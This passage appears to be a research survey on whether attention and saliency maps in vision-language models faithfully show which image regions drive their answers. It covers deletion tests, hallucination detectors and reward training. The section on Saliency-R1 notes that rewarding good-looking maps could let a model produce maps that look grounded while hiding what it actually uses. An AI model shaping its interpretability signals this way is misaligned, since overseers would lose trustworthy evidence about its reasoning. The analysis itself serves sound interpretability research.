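The dispute about attention began with text-only models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. If so, a map of the weights cannot be the only account of how the model reached it. The same year, Serrano and Smith found that attention weights are only a noisy guide to which inputs matter.

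Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account because the attention weights were trained together with the rest of it.

"Attention is not not Explanation" defends attention well as one possible explanation. For grounding, the narrower question is whether hiding a highly attended patch changes the word more than hiding another patch does. Jain and Wallace's finding that different attention weights can give the same prediction does not settle this, because a model may still use what it attends to.

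*AnswerMap* (Song et al., 2026) reports that the faithfulness of attention in vision-language models varies from input to input, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. This would happen if a model could get "green" from either the bananas or the leaves.

Sadanandan and Behzadan hid each of 256 patches of an X-ray in turn and recorded how far the model's answer shifted. In the original MedGemma, the correlation between the size of the shift and the attention weight was −0.098, so patches that mattered more tended to receive slightly less attention. In LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, it was +0.137. But LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was very little dependence on the image for an attention map to reflect. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlation was +0.061. All these correlations are weak, and they may underestimate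 how well attention reflects the model's use of the image, because hiding one small patch has little effect if its neighbours hold the same information.

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a counter-example from its own model, which has a component trained to find relevant regions. Hiding the regions this component attended to lowered accuracy on V\*, the questions about small details, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Hiding the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. Attention can therefore be a good guide to what a model uses, at least when one component is trained to find relevant regions and the evidence is in one small place.

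### Attention and correct answers

In May 2026, Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation between the sharpness of a model's attention map and whether its answer was correct, although people often take a sharp map as a sign that they can trust the answer. They tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how widely each map spread its attention and how many separate bright areas it had. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with a correct answer was −0.012 for the spread and 0.001 for the number of bright areas. Both 95% intervals included zero and stayed within 0.05 of it.

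In one case, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed a single compact spot, but it incorrectly answered "no".

Hiding the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that models need attention to extract information, but that the map's shape does not show whether they will interpret it correctly. Hiding a random 30% of patches would also have lowered accuracy, so these figures overstate how much the most attended patches in particular mattered.

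The attention weights carried some information about correctness. A classifier that used all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5's attention separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe on the model's internal vectors scored 0.956 on yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains. The study's two measures describe how compact a map is, not whether it covers the right object, so attention to the right object might still predict correctness.

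Other work suggests that visual attention would be an unreliable predictor of whether the text is correct. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deeper layers of vision-language models often attend to the region with the evidence even when the answer is wrong. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where the attention map covers the right region but the text gives the wrong attribute. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that in the middle and later layers, objects a model invents receive as much visual attention as objects that are in the image.

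A model's mention of an object that isn't there can also depend on the picture. Chen and colleagues traced LLaVA-1.5's false report of a snowboard to a surfboard in the photograph. *AnswerMap* examined "yes" answers to questions about whether an object was present. Hiding the attribution map's brightest region reversed 69.5% of the false answers and 41.0% of the true ones, while hiding a random region reversed 11.2% of the false answers and 1.4% of the true ones. So a false answer can pass a deletion test more easily than a true one, perhaps because the model was less confident in it to begin with.

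### Attention to the model's own words

A detector from Los Alamos National Laboratory looks for the opposite sign, attention to text the model has already written. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, propose the Prelim Attention Score, which adds up an object word's attention to the earlier words of the description and averages over the H heads of the first layer:

score = (1/H) · Σₕ Σⱼ weight(object word, earlier word j)

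A high score suggests that the model inferred the object from its own text. *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026) reports that the laboratory presented the method at a conference in June 2026 as a way to check outputs while a model runs.

The score separated invented objects from real ones fairly well, averaging 0.850 across three older open models and two sets of photographs, where 0.5 is again chance. The best earlier method, which adds up attention to the image, averaged 0.803 but did better than the score on one of the two sets with MiniGPT-4.

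It is less clear that the method works for the reason its name suggests. On one of the sets, attention to earlier output words in the first layer averaged 0.848, compared with 0.847 for attention to the user's instruction and 0.835 for attention to the token that marks the start of the text. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues explain that attention weights must add up to 1, so when one share rises, the others tend to fall.

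A word's position in the description could also explain the pattern. When an object appears later, the model has more earlier words to attend to, which leaves a smaller share of attention for everything else. If invented objects tend to come late in long descriptions, the score could be detecting them partly by their position. Comparing real and invented objects at the same position in the text would test this.

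The score also fails on timing as evidence of grounding, because the paper takes the weights from the object word's own position, which the model processes only after it has chosen the word. This timing doesn't matter for a detector, which only has to be right often enough.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tried a more direct measure of dependence. They compared the model's prediction for the actual photograph with its average prediction for other photographs, keeping the earlier words the same. The best version averaged 0.822, slightly below the attention score. This may be partly because some invented objects, like the snowboard, do depend on the photograph.

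### Rewarding good-looking maps

Gong and colleagues developed their maps in order to train a model with them. Saliency-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL that they trained by reinforcement learning on about 8,000 questions, each with a box around the relevant part of the picture. Besides rewards for a correct answer and the right format, the model earned

saliency reward = heat inside the box / heat in the whole picture

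On held-out questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's average share of heat inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, and its hit rate in the Pointing Game rose from 24.5% to 38.6%. Gong and colleagues present this as better interpretability, but training rewarded the first measure, and the second is closely related to it. A comparison model trained without the saliency reward reached 25.3% and 32.6%, so the reward accounts for a little under half of each gain. These percentages should be compared with the share of the picture that the box covers, which is what a map with evenly spread heat would score.

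There is some evidence that the saliency reward changed more than the appearance of the maps, because two results would be hard to explain otherwise. Saliency-R1 was 1.5% more accurate on average across nine benchmarks than a model trained without the saliency reward. A version that received only the saliency reward, and none for correct answers, was just 0.6% less accurate than the full one.

However, as after gaze training, the maps are weaker evidence than before because the reward alone could explain why they highlight the bananas. The maps leave out negative and indirect contributions, so a model could increase the contribution from the bananas and cancel it elsewhere without changing the word. Nobody has shown that Saliency-R1 does this, but its maps could not reveal it.

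Rewards based on changing the picture are harder to satisfy in this way. *Evidence-RL* rewards a model when its answer depends on the evidence region, and *Faithful-MR1* (2026), another method for training visual attention, masks the image to identify the words that depend on it. A model could still learn to satisfy the reward only for a particular kind of mask, so the final test should change the picture in a way that training did not.

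Gong and colleagues ran their deletion and insertion tests on the 3-billion-parameter base model, before saliency training. The results support the method for making maps, but not the trained model's maps. To use the trained model's maps as evidence, researchers would have to repeat the tests after training, with random and competing regions as controls, and check whether hiding the bananas lowers the probability of "green" more than it did before training.
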